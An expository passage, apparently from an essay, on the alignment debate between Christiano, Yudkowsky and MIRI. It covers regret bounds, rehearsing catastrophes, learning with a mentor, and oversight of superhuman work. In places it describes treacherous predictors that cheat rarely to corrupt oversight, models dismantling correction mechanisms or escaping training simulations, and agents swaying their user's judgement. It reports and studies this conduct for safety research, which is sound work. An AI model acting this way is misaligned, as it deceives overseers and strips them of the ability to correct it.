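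If careless developers can get good long-range reasoning by brute force, aligned AI can compete only if careful developers have a safe way to get it too. Taylor reported that Christiano mostly agreed and that he favoured foundations research on this particular problem, though he would have done it quite differently from MIRI. She considered this agreement a great deal of progress in the overall dispute.

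Taylor also suggested how the two programmes might fit together. Theorists would look for an algorithm that finds simple, generalizing rules of reasoning, even if it needed an impossible amount of computation. A method like ALBA, an early version of Christiano's amplification scheme, could then distill it into a fast trained system. She admitted that her picture of this was vague and that she did not quite understand how Christiano meant to solve the problem.

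In a separate discussion, Christiano drew another connection, describing MIRI's goal as breaking thinking down into steps that programmers can specify exactly, such as making one logical deduction or adjusting the probability of one hypothesis. Amplification has to break thinking down into steps that a person can do. He argued that a solution to MIRI's problem would also solve his, because a person can do anything a transistor can, but that the reverse need not hold. One respondent objected that if the finished theory required searching all possible actions for the one with the highest utility, the person in the amplification scheme could not follow it, because people do not have a utility function to put in.

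### Yudkowsky's overall objection

The case for foundations also needs reasons to think the alternative fails, and Yudkowsky gave some in a 2018 critique on MIRI's blog. Besides his specific objections, he objected to the scheme as a whole. Christiano could set many of its variables in different ways, including how exactly the models imitate people, how long each copy works, how intelligent the copies are, and how much computation the whole scheme uses. Yudkowsky could see no "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables where this whole scheme works". When he raised a difficulty, Christiano's answer would deal with that difficulty but seemed to make another one worse.

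Imitation is the clearest example. An AI that could copy a trustworthy person perfectly would already be a dangerous superintelligence. A weaker AI would make a rougher copy, which would not be guaranteed to be trustworthy. Using many powerful but untrusted AIs to check each other might restore that guarantee, but it would take too many resources to be practical.

Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme could produce a powerful aligned AI only if its builders already had an aligned superintelligence. But he wrote that he might have misunderstood the proposal, and he recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. He also said that he could not point to any MIRI paper that would work to align a general AI. He thought a sensible researcher at that stage would have ideas for a few of the problems and a map with the big unsolved areas clearly marked.

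Christiano agreed that nobody was claiming to have finished, and said the main question was which directions were most promising. The overall objection is serious for anyone who wants to rely on amplification, since a scheme doesn't work if its parts need incompatible conditions. But it is an incomplete argument for doing foundations first. The foundations programme had no full design in 2018 either, so nobody could check whether its own parts fitted together.

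### Christiano's counter-charge

Christiano went further and argued that the foundations agenda would not help much with the problems Yudkowsky had raised. He thought it was a mistake to expect work on any of four topics in the agenda to make the situation "qualitatively better". The topics were logical uncertainty, tiling agents (how a system can build a successor and trust it to keep the same goals), decision theory (what rule an agent should use to choose among actions), and naturalized induction (how an agent should form beliefs about a world that contains the agent itself).

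He reasoned that most of the hardest problems arise whichever programme one follows. Anyone who builds a capable AI has to know which forms of optimization cause trouble, how to tell whether a piece of work was also optimized for something harmful, and how to keep unwanted goal-seekers from arising inside a system as intelligent as its makers. He preferred to work through the philosophical issues as they came up in a concrete plan, where it would be clearer which of them mattered.

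Taylor described a related doubt. Foundations researchers often start with an ideal agent that has a utility function and consistent probabilities, then ask how to relax the ideal to fit a real machine. This leads to problems such as decision theory and ontology identification, which means connecting an AI's goals to the world when the AI's concepts differ from ours. But people help each other without a settled utility function or decision theory, and an AI that pursued only a person's narrow, everyday aims might not need these problems solved either. Taylor thought MIRI was wary because this idea was vague and the same confusions might return once someone made it precise. She expected that narrow aims would avoid them. She proposed building simple mathematical models of agents with narrow aims and no proper utility function, though she would not have been surprised if the models turned out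 messy.

Christiano argued that both programmes face the same difficulties, because theorists who found dangerous hypotheses inside an ideal reasoner would have to inspect those hypotheses or exclude the bad ones, just as machine-learning researchers would. One defender of foundations replied that this treats the ideal reasoner as fixed. If Solomonoff induction gives power to malign agents, the defender argued, it is probably the wrong definition of good induction, and theorists should look for a better one instead of adding safeguards. Being able to replace the definition is an advantage of theory if a better one exists.

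Christiano also objected that foundations research might require its users to give up large-scale machine learning. He regarded this as the last resort and "a very serious handicap", but it was the main way he could see the research solving these problems instead of postponing them. Even if alignment were as hard as proving that P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, he was not sure that giving up large-scale machine learning would be the better bet.

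Soares was more hopeful that theory would be worth the effort. He offered another researcher the analogy of Judea Pearl, whose diagrams of cause and effect gave statisticians and computer scientists a plainly better tool. The researcher had seen no good argument for expecting a similar insight here. Taylor's list also includes an opposing intuition, that good reasoning may be as messy in its details as biology. AI researchers have often tried to write down idealized rules for how people think, and this has not always produced the most capable systems. Deep learning succeeded by letting systems learn their own rules.

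Christiano's position on this point has since gained support, because the most capable AI systems of 2026 are trained neural networks. But their success is evidence about how to make AI capable, and it does not answer Taylor's question about what grounds anyone has for believing such a system is aligned.

### Wei Dai's doubts about both programmes

Wei Dai replied to Taylor's map with two disagreements between Christiano and MIRI, on each of which he was more pessimistic than either.

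The first is about how much help people need to work out what they really value. Some of the answer depends on unsolved philosophy, such as how to compare populations of different sizes or which beings are conscious. Under MIRI's proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. According to Dai, MIRI thought people would need a great deal of support and correction to work this out, but did not expect this problem to stop the project. In 2012 Christiano imagined a person thinking in a sheltered simulated environment. His later proposals left people in the ordinary world, where they might have to handle manipulative messages from superintelligent AIs under time pressure.

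Dai saw little reason for confidence in either plan. He thought almost nothing is known about how philosophical thinking works or what counts as progress in it. Where people cannot check their ideas by experiment or proof, as in politics and religion, their opinions tend to diverge. Even after someone found a workable approach to studying philosophical thinking, Dai expected that understanding it well enough to build into an AI would take many decades. He pointed out that researchers are still unsure how expected utility applies to bargaining, many decades after it was proposed.

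Christiano and Dai discussed a thought experiment in which an AI keeps a group of people safe in a box for a hundred years while they decide what it should do. They could settle some questions and leave the rest for another hundred years. Christiano thought the group did not have to be very good at philosophy. It only had to be able to make itself wiser without losing its values, and the AI only had to understand what it means to keep the box secure and give the people control. Dai thought the group would eventually have to solve every important philosophical problem, and would have to refrain from using its enormous power until it knew how to do so safely. He also thought the box would be hard to defend, because an AI can copy itself and move to better hardware while people in a box can't.

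They also disagreed about bargaining, in a case that shows how a gap in philosophical understanding might lead to real losses. Suppose two equally powerful parties, A and B, want to avoid a fight. Christiano suggested that they could build an agent to take control of the resources and later flip a coin to decide which of them gets to use the agent. Dai objected that this treats the parties very differently if A values each extra unit equally while B cares about the logarithm of what it has. Say there are 100 units, and the winner gets 99 and the loser 1. A is indifferent between the coin flip and an even split, since both give it 50 units on average. To B, the coin flip is worth only about as much as 10 units for certain. If failed talks lead to the coin flip, B enters the talks in a much weaker position. Christiano replied that the real alternative is already something like a coin flip,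 because a party that does not mind risk can keep gambling until it is either ruined or able to win a war.

Christiano compared urgent philosophical problems to dangerous new technologies. Either could do great harm to a world with aligned AI, but he did not see how that risk could change the value of alignment research by more than a factor of about two.

Dai's second disagreement was about whether aligned AI could compete. Christiano wanted it to match its rivals, and MIRI wanted it to beat them so that it could prevent other systems from improving themselves out of control. Dai expected it to do neither. An AI that serves complex human values, and is built around a human controller or a long process of working out those values, has more parts to design and maintain than one that makes paperclips, and more places for an enemy to attack. Each new version would also have to stay aligned with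 values that nobody had fully written down. Dai wanted other researchers to look for approaches that depended on different assumptions, since he doubted that the assumptions behind these two would hold, but he did not want either side to stop its work.

### MIRI's change of course

MIRI had changed direction several times before it left the foundations programme. In its mission and strategy update, MIRI (2024) recalled that its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. Agent foundations became its main focus in 2013. From 2017 to 2020 it put most of its effort into new research directions that involved much more engineering. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this effort had "largely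 failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work.

That admission was about the engineering-heavy work that began in 2017, not agent foundations. MIRI continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale through 2021 and 2022.

MIRI turned to policy in 2023. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and in a poll that autumn its researchers' median estimate was nine years until artificial general intelligence. The public and politicians also took warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. MIRI therefore lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, but became more hopeful that governments might agree to stop. Its first objective became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky and Soares now believed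 that people should not attempt alignment at all at their present level of intelligence. They preferred to enhance human intelligence first, for example by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. One MIRI member disagreed with the turn to policy and added a note to the update, arguing that the institute was better at research than at public campaigning and could use its foundations experience to help write safety standards.

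In June 2024 the Agent Foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant, left MIRI. In its newsletter that month, MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in the time available. Abram Demski, who lost his job, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team (abramdemski, 2024).

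A reader of the newsletter asked why MIRI, if it wanted a long pause in AI development, would not support the research that would make use of the pause. A staff member answered that the institute's leaders "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations" to keep funding it themselves, though the staff member was glad the work existed. So the shortage of time cited in the newsletter was probably not the only reason for the decision. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision, but changed their mind after talking to the team. This reader thought the researchers would do better raising their own money and choosing their own questions than working inside an institute that did not believe in the work.

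MIRI still makes the argument for foundations after the closure, but now uses it to support a halt. In *The Problem*, Bensinger and colleagues write that developers grow modern AIs instead of designing them, and that nobody can tell why such an AI makes a given choice. Training rewards particular behaviours, and a system can pass an ethics test without having the values behind the answers. They compare this to training a tiger not to eat its keeper. The tiger learns to connect certain actions with the whip, but does not come to share the keeper's wish to stay alive, and may attack if the keeper forgets to feed it.

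Bensinger and colleagues allow that a theory of intelligence might in principle connect how a system behaves in training with how it will behave once it has real power. They say that researchers are nowhere near having such a theory, and that its first real test would come when failure could no longer be corrected. The second point weakens the case for foundations as well as for feedback, because a principled theory would have to pass the same test. They think alignment could easily take several generations of researchers, and they want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down frontier AI projects. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not act aggressively and soon.

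Most of MIRI's recent research concerns governance, though MIRI also mentioned "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research" in its December 2025 fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2025). In August and September 2026, its Technical Governance Team posted on the *MIRI TGT Blog* about how to verify what others are doing with their computing power, how to set legal thresholds for training runs, and whether society would respond to a serious AI accident.

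### Who works on foundations in 2026

Several smaller groups now do foundations research. John Wentworth continues his work on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds will tend to settle on many of the same concepts. A former manager of MIRI's communications team joined him full time in January 2026, partly to write down ideas Wentworth had never properly explained. In March, Iliad held a five-day conference on the mathematics of agency at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. It was planned as the third conference of its kind, for about 35 people (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel et al., 2025, *Announcing*).

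Agent-foundations researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to use. According to the essay *Agent foundations*, they study real-world agents with almost entirely mathematical methods, because what makes something an agent should not depend on what it is made of. In his Carnegie Mellon slides *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, Vincent Conitzer asks whether agency is a good way to think about AI systems, and whether researchers move too easily between theories of abstract superintelligence and today's language models.

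The old camps now share some institutions. The Alignment Journal publishes research on the scientific foundations of understanding and steering AI. The theorist Vanessa Kosoy is on its senior editorial board, and Christiano and Geoffrey Irving are among its advisers.

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has revived the hope of working out foundations first, this time with cryptography as the model. Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety group to start it. They point out that code designers once had to patch their codes each time somebody broke one. Modern cryptography began when researchers defined security precisely and built methods that met the definition under stated mathematical assumptions. RESI wants similar definitions for AI, along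 with proofs of what is impossible and results on whether several safe parts remain safe when combined, a question Yudkowsky also asked in 2018.

Cryptographers could say fairly exactly what an attacker must not be able to do, but alignment researchers may not be able to define what they must prevent as precisely. Christiano observed in 2018 that nobody could fully specify a catastrophe. RESI's founders treat finding the right definitions as part of the research. Yudkowsky and Soares abandoned such work because they worried there was too little time, but RESI's founders expect frontier AI tools to speed up the search for definitions and proofs. They also think partial results could be useful in current systems before the theory is complete.

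## Do online learning guarantees rule out a single fatal mistake?

RESI hopes to define safety precisely enough to prove things about AI. Learning theory already has proofs about systems that learn from feedback, and Christiano wanted to build on one kind, the online guarantee. It limits a learner's total regret, but that total can look low even if one of the learner's decisions killed everyone. Christiano and his critics agree that the guarantee is not enough on its own, but disagree about whether anyone can supply what is missing.

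### What a regret bound promises

Suppose a learner makes T decisions in a row, and write uₜ(c) for the payoff that strategy c would have earned on decision t. The learner's regret against a comparison class C is

R(T) = max over c in C of Σₜ uₜ(c) − Σₜ uₜ(learner),

where both sums run over all T decisions.

In his Arbital essay on online guarantees, Christiano wrote that he wanted to reason in advance about what people could build out of an AI that predicts well. To do this, he needed a precise definition of "predicts well", and he chose low regret. A bound on regret is almost as easy to achieve as the usual batch guarantee and requires no assumptions about the distribution of the data.

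The size of the bound depends on whether the learner finds out how the strategies it did not follow would have done. A weather forecaster does, because once the day's weather is known, anyone can score every forecasting rule, including those nobody used. With this feedback, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of strategies in the class.

The proof uses a forecaster that starts with equal weights on N predictors and forecasts with their weighted average. After each outcome, it multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability that predictor gave to what happened. The forecaster therefore gives the whole sequence of outcomes at least 1/N of the probability that the best predictor gave it. Under a scoring rule called log loss, any forecaster that gives the actual outcome probability p loses ln(1/p), measured in nats. So the weighted average loses at most ln N more than the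 best predictor in total, however many forecasts it makes. That limit is about 13.8 nats for a million predictors and only about 20.7 for a billion.

Reinforcement learning usually lacks this advantage. If one of a million levers always pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, pulling one lever reveals nothing about what the others pay, so a learner may pull 999,999 of them before it finds the good one. Christiano noted that regret in such cases is typically linear in the size of the class, because the learner has to try each option. Trying each option is unacceptable if one of them is fatal. Some cases fall in between, and Christiano hoped amplification would be one of them. The amplified overseer can demonstrate a good answer, so the model need not find one by trial and error.

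Even the small bound for prediction allows disastrous errors. Suppose one of the million predictors is always certain and always right. Giving the truth a probability of 1/1000 adds 6.9 nats of loss, so the bound permits two such failures. The weighted average can actually fail twice. If 999,000 predictors are certain of the same wrong answer to one question, the average gives the truth a probability of 1/1000. Only the other thousand predictors keep any weight, and if 999 of them are certain of a wrong answer to a later question, the average fails as badly again. Over a million forecasts, its average loss is still only about 0.000014 nats. The bound doesn't prevent the two failures from falling on the two forecasts that matter most.

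A guarantee for an agent that acts is also ambiguous when its actions can influence the user's judgement. Suppose the user scores every action the agent could have taken, after being influenced by the one it took. The agent might predict these scores and choose the action with the highest one. Or it might predict, for each action, what the scores would be if it took that action, in which case it can do well by making the user more generous. Christiano pointed out that these two approaches call for different guarantees. He thought the guarantee for the first was typically easier to get and more useful for keeping AI under control.

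### Points for trivia

Christiano's essay also describes a much larger loophole. Suppose users know only that a system called Predict does as well overall as any human forecaster. Predict happens to be far better than people at predicting some trivial detail that looks random to them. Each time it gets the detail right, that can offset one completely wrong prediction that users rely on for an important decision. If there is more trivia than there are important decisions, Predict can be wrong on every important decision and still match human forecasters overall.

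Suppose predictions are scored by log loss, and a person can do no better than give the detail a probability of one half. A system that knows the answer gains ln 2, or 0.69 nats, over the person each time. Ten such gains offset the loss from once giving the truth a probability of 1/1000. A system that predicts thousands of trivial details a day could therefore gain enough to offset a great many disastrous errors in its total loss.

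Christiano thought this would be very unnatural behaviour, and proposed to exclude it with a richer comparison class. A person working with Predict could use its answers on the trivia and rely on ordinary human judgement for the important decisions. This team would score far better than Predict alone. If the comparison class contains every strategy that people could carry out while consulting Predict, then a Predict that does well on trivia but badly on important decisions has high regret and breaks the guarantee. Christiano called this approach unsatisfying, "to say the least". Predict's lead on trivia would no longer offset its mistakes elsewhere, but the guarantee would still allow some regret, and Predict could incur it on the few decisions that matter.

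### How many human samples expose a bad predictor

Yudkowsky asked how much human feedback it would take to expose a predictor that cheats very rarely, whatever its reason for cheating. In his 2018 critique on MIRI's blog, he imagined a bureaucracy of simulated people who send each other a quadrillion messages. He supposed that a hostile predictor could corrupt the result by targeting a billion of these messages and replacing each with a probability of one in a million, or a thousand replacements on average.

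To do this, the predictor must take a millionth of the probability away from the things a real person might write. Each time the overseers ask a real person and get an ordinary message, the odds of the hostile predictor relative to an honest one are multiplied by 999,999/1,000,000. After a million samples, the odds have fallen to 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of their starting value. Reaching odds of 1000 to 1 against the hostile predictor takes ln 1000, or about 6.9, times as many samples, which is about seven million. Each sample is one person thinking for a day, so this requires about 19,000 years of human thought.

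Yudkowsky then doubled the figure to 14 million. A million hostile predictors could place different bets on events like coin flips, and about a thousand of them would gain a lead of 1000 to 1 by luck. He suspected, but wasn't sure, that the overseers would need 14 million samples to remove each bad predictor.

Christiano replied that his best guess was "O(1) samples per bad predictor" under plausible assumptions, meaning a number that does not grow as the cheating becomes rarer. He expected the mathematical problem to be tricky, but not frightening compared with the others his approach faced. After five more minutes' thought, Yudkowsky added that he might see a way to use fewer samples, though he expected it to fail for imperfect imitations.

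Christiano's guess followed earlier work on active learning, in which the overseers choose which questions to put to a person. *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors* considers a system that answers 100,000 questions a day, when a person has time to answer only one of them. A day goes well only if all the system's answers are acceptable. If the system gives one bad answer every day, overseers who check one random question a day will take about 274 years, on average, to find one. If they instead ask about a question on which several candidate predictors disagree, they may find a bad answer on the first day. *Active learning for opaque predictors* observes that a hypothesis may go wrong in only a few strategically chosen situations, but that the first human answer in one of them eliminates it.

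*A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* considers n predictors, one of them good and the others possibly "arbitrarily evil". If each predictor gives definite answers, every question they disagree on eliminates at least one, so the overseers need at most n − 1 human answers. This bound fits Christiano's estimate, but it does not fully address Yudkowsky's example. His hostile predictor is very slightly wrong about a billion messages instead of badly wrong about a few, so a human answer about any one of them is still very weak evidence.

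The number of bad predictors may also be enormous. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Michael Cohen and his co-authors announced a system that imitates a person and asks for help whenever plausible models of that person disagree. It asks less and less often, and they could limit the probability of any event that would have been unlikely with the person in charge. In the discussion that followed, Christiano described a hard case with N models, one of them correct. On one decision, all the bad models recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the other decisions, a single bad model predicts that the correct action would be catastrophic. The system can't tell these decisions apart, so it has to ask the person every time. He thought the initial probability of the correct model might be less than 1 in 2 to the power of 10¹⁴.

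Another researcher sketched a rule that needs fewer human answers. Let δ be the initial weight of the correct model and ε the total weight of all the treacherous ones. The system drops every model that a human answer has contradicted. It answers without help if one answer leads the other by more than ε, or if none of the remaining models supports the other answer. This rule requires roughly ln(1/ε) + ε/δ human answers. If the treacherous models together have a hundred times the weight of the correct one, that is a little over a hundred questions. Christiano accepted the calculation for the simple case, but gave significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) or more. Cohen expected a much smaller ratio, because a treacherous model must compute the honest answer before it can give a different one. Cohen and Hutter (2025) have since disputed the wider worry, arguing in *Imitation Learning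 is Probably Existentially Safe* that the published reasons for expecting extinction from AI that imitates people are mistaken.

Yudkowsky's figure of 14 million is therefore not a general lower limit, since overseers who choose their questions well can sometimes manage with far fewer. But using one sample per bad predictor keeps the total small only if there are not too many bad predictors, and nobody in these exchanges had a way to count them.

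### Low stakes and high stakes

Christiano later identified the part of alignment for which a regret bound would be enough. In *Low stakes alignment*, he calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. This requires, among other things, that no AI can quickly corrupt its own training or seize control of resources. When circumstances change, the system may do badly for a while, but its developers keep training it on the decisions it faces, and it adapts before anything irreversible happens.

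He states the goal as a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would achieve, meaning that the shortfall is at most some constant times ρk√T. Here T is the number of decisions, ρ is the largest difference that any one decision can make to total utility, and k is the delay, counted in decisions, before the developers can train the system on what has just happened.

For a million decisions worth up to one unit each, with a delay of ten, the permitted shortfall is 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 units, leaving out the constant. That is one per cent of the million at stake. If a single decision can destroy everything, ρ is a million and the permitted shortfall is ten billion units. This is ten thousand times the total at stake, so the formula still holds but no longer rules out any outcome.

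To show that the goal is reachable, Christiano scores each decision by what would follow if the system made that decision and then behaved perfectly afterward. The total shortfall is then the sum of the damage from each decision. Gradient descent keeps such a sum within √T if the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. A neural network's loss is not convex, but Christiano expected a similar bound anyway, partly because the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with one. He also argued that any satisfactory alignment scheme must already explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one.

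A low-stakes situation can still be dangerous. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI could still ruin that world if people could not understand the steps. The outcome there depends entirely on giving the system a good objective, so he wanted to isolate the low-stakes problem and work on it first. The rest of alignment is handling catastrophes, a problem he did not yet know quite how to formulate.

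Christiano and Yudkowsky largely agree on why the remaining problem is hard. In an argument over Yudkowsky's claim that trained systems only roughly learn what their trainers intend, Christiano said that frequent retraining deals with ordinary errors, but that a model that fails by dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it is a harder case. He hoped to train models to keep a very wide margin around the few actions that nobody can undo. A model that cautious would not have to match human intentions exactly.

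One critic answered that this margin is not available for the most important uses of AI. If the task is to prevent a nuclear war, avoiding catastrophe is the whole task, so it can't be handled separately. Developers could divide the task into many small decisions and have several copies of the AI vote on each. This protects against scattered errors, but an AI with a mistaken picture of the world will make the same error in many decisions at once.

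### Rehearsing catastrophes

*Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) models the high-stakes case. An agent goes through a series of episodes, each of which produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the agent observed and did. An oracle can judge whether any transcript, real or invented, is catastrophic. For a weak system the oracle might be a person, but for a powerful one it would have to be a team of people and AIs more competent than the system, with a solution to informed oversight. The agent cannot consult the oracle while acting in the real world, because there is no time to wait for a reviewer, and a single catastrophic transcript there counts as total failure.

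Before every real episode, the developers rehearse by running the agent in every possible environment. Whenever the oracle finds a catastrophic transcript, they add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again. Christiano showed that this process ends if the agent is a competent learner. The number of failures in rehearsal is at most about the number the agent needs to learn a policy that avoids catastrophe, plus one per episode. The agent still makes the limited number of mistakes that an online guarantee allows, but it makes them in rehearsal, where they do no harm.

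The search is too large to carry out. Even if an environment consists of only 100 yes-or-no observations, there are about 10³⁰ possible environments. Christiano therefore suggested replacing the search with adversarial training, set up as a game. A second AI plays the environment and wins if it provokes a catastrophe. The real episode begins only after the second AI has failed to win a set number of games. Christiano thought this could not work on its own.

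Rohin Shah questioned the model's assumption that some policies avoid catastrophe whatever the environment does. If the oracle judges only by outcomes and the environment can do anything, some environments will produce a disaster however well the agent behaves. The developers must therefore either limit what the environment can do or have the oracle judge whether the agent knowingly caused harm. Shah thought the second option came close to training a corrigible agent.

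Christiano also proposed a way to get worst-case safety from an average-case guarantee. An amplified system would repeatedly search for inputs on which a newly trained model would behave malignly. If the system searches badly ten per cent of the time, ten per cent of the tests are worthless, but it does not follow that the new model fails on ten per cent of its inputs.

A sceptical reader objected that regret might not be spread so evenly. A system that is still 1,000 mistakes short of its bound could get the next 1,000 tests wrong without breaking any guarantee. Christiano agreed, and said the developers would then have to run 1,001 tests, probably still a tiny share of the whole training run. The reader also worried that new situations would come up after deployment, when human feedback might be far too slow for a fast-thinking AI. Christiano thought it more likely than not that the human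 part could shrink to very small questions or disappear, provided that amplification worked at all. His answer to the first point is sound if a system can learn to search for malign behaviour well on average, which is a strong condition. He said himself that his approach fails anyway if developers cannot certify that a model is benign.

*Online Learning 2*, which is based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's, makes part of this precise. The learner has an exploration phase in which it may choose catastrophic options, because they are simulated or human overseers only evaluate them. It must then settle on one option for real use. If an option is catastrophic on one input in a million, it takes about a million tests on ordinary inputs to reveal it. But if the learner has a guess about where the danger lies, and the guess gives every dangerous input at least a hundredth of its proper weight, about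 one test in a hundred will hit a catastrophe. The number of tests then depends on the quality of the guess, not on how small a risk the designers will accept.

According to the write-up, a guess this good for every option and every input may be very difficult to find, and the argument fails if the AI can escape from its training simulation. Follow-up work removed the separate exploration phase and allowed an opponent to choose the cases. Both the regret and the number of exploratory steps then grow like T^(5/6), which is 100,000 for a million steps, ignoring constants. The proof assumes that at least one option has no risk and that the learner already has reasonable estimates of how often to check for danger.

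An early test with language models showed that adversarial training made failures harder to find but was far from ruling them out. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), researchers trained a classifier to filter a model's outputs and paid contractors to find cases that it missed. Adversarial training did not make the filter worse on ordinary cases, and it raised the time contractors needed to find a missed case from 20 minutes to 44. For contractors with a special search tool, the time rose from 13 minutes to 26.

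### Asking a mentor for help

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) gives the most direct mathematical answer to whether online learning guarantees rule out a single fatal mistake. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe. It never observes the payoffs, because in real life people see only whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

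The change from a sum to a product matters a great deal. Consider an agent whose risk at each step is 1/√T, with a mentor who is perfectly safe. Under the usual sum its total regret is √T, and its average regret goes to zero as T grows, which learning theorists normally count as success. With 10,000 steps the risk is one per cent each time, and the probability of surviving them all is less than one in 10⁴³. Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as

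ln(mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe) − ln(agent's probability of avoiding catastrophe),

and require the total, not the average, to go to zero. They also require the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to go to zero, so that it eventually manages almost alone.

They first prove that no algorithm can do this in general. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into f equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in another. If the agent can ask far fewer questions than there are sections, it has to guess in most sections and is wrong about half the time.

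For example, suppose the agent takes a million steps and asks for help 100 times, and there are 10,000 sections. In the worst case the proof allows, each wrong action adds an average risk of one in 40,000. About 500,000 wrong actions then give a regret of 12.5, which leaves roughly a four-in-a-million chance of avoiding catastrophe. As the number of steps T grows, the worst-case probability of catastrophe approaches 1 for any algorithm that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps, even if the mentor never makes a mistake.

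The positive theorem adds conditions that exclude this case. The mentor must follow a fixed policy and must never be hopelessly unsafe. The policy must also belong to a known class that a learner could master in ordinary online learning, where no single mistake is fatal. The Littlestone dimension measures how hard a class is to learn in that setting, and is roughly the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner. A bound on the VC dimension, which is a weaker condition, is enough if the opponent can choose only a reasonably spread-out distribution of inputs and not the exact inputs.

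The remaining condition is local generalization, which limits how much safety is lost by taking in situation x the action that the mentor would take in situation x′. Compared with taking the right action, the loss must be at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L. Plaut and colleagues give the example of an X-ray. If a doctor can safely ignore a 3-millimetre spot, then a 3.1-millimetre spot with the same density and location is probably safe to ignore too. They prove that without some condition of this kind, the problem is impossible even for an easily learned class.

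Their algorithm keeps weights on many candidate policies, much like the weighted forecasters described above, and occasionally asks the mentor at random to update them. It follows a policy chosen according to these weights, but asks the mentor instead if the current input is far from every earlier input on which the mentor took the proposed action. The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and asking about unfamiliar inputs keeps the risk from each mistake small. Over a million steps with single-number inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes. Each adds a risk of about one in 10,000, so the total risk is about one percentage point above the mentor's. The agent asks for help about 100,000 times.

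The result shows that a guarantee against irreparable mistakes is mathematically possible, which the online guarantees in Christiano's essay did not establish. But the agent's requests for help become rare much more slowly when the inputs are more complicated. For inputs described by n numbers, the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks like T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps. With ten numbers, the agent needs about 10⁴² steps before that share falls to a tenth. The algorithm also needs a lot of computation because it has to keep track of an enormous number of policies. Plaut and colleagues hope that known techniques will reduce this computation.

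### The conditions for a superhuman system

Both sides would dispute parts of a safety case for a superhuman AI that relied on this theorem. Yudkowsky would probably object first that the theorem only makes the agent almost as safe as its mentor, which isn't enough if the mentor cannot tell which superhuman actions are safe. Plaut and colleagues say that an application with no reliably safe mentor should perhaps be avoided. Christiano would offer an amplified overseer as the mentor, but his overseer improves with every round of amplification. The theorem assumes that the mentor's policy never changes, so it would at best apply to one round at a time. Christiano would also dispute the assumption that the agent can always ask its mentor, since his own model of catastrophes assumes that the agent has no time to ask.

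Yudkowsky and Christiano have both given reasons to doubt local generalization. In Yudkowsky's example, a program that solves Rubik's Cube might differ by only a few lines from one that also sends out phone signals, so outputs with similar text can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Plaut and colleagues reply that a different description of the inputs may put dangerous cases far from harmless ones, and that the agent only needs to recognize when an input is unfamiliar. They leave open whether existing methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs measure the right kind of distance. Christiano's doubts about relying on a system to generalize correctly apply here too.

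Christiano and Yudkowsky would disagree most about whether the mentor's policy is learnable. The bound on regret grows in proportion to the dimension of the policy class, and a class large enough to include everything a superhuman overseer might do could have a very high dimension. Christiano proposes breaking each task into subtasks that are not too hard for the model to learn. Yudkowsky doubts that the most important kinds of thinking can be broken up this way.

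Christiano would also want more than the theorem offers, because he wants aligned AI to keep up with its unaligned rivals, and this agent only learns to avoid catastrophe about as well as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues leave open the harder problem of whether an agent that gets a single attempt, in a world where some actions are irreversible, can also earn nearly as much reward as possible while needing help less and less often.

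## Can an overseer judge work it could not have done?

An agent that asks a mentor for help ends up almost as safe as the mentor, so the method works only if the mentor can tell safe actions from dangerous ones. Every form of feedback-based alignment needs an overseer with a similar ability. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, describes someone who asks an AI for a long report on public policy or scientific experiments. If this person doesn't understand the science, they can't tell whether the report is right, so they can't reward the AI for making it better. Yudkowsky thinks this problem gets worse as AI becomes more useful. Christiano and Irving agree that an unaided person would fail, and have spent years looking for ways to help the overseer.

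### X and only X

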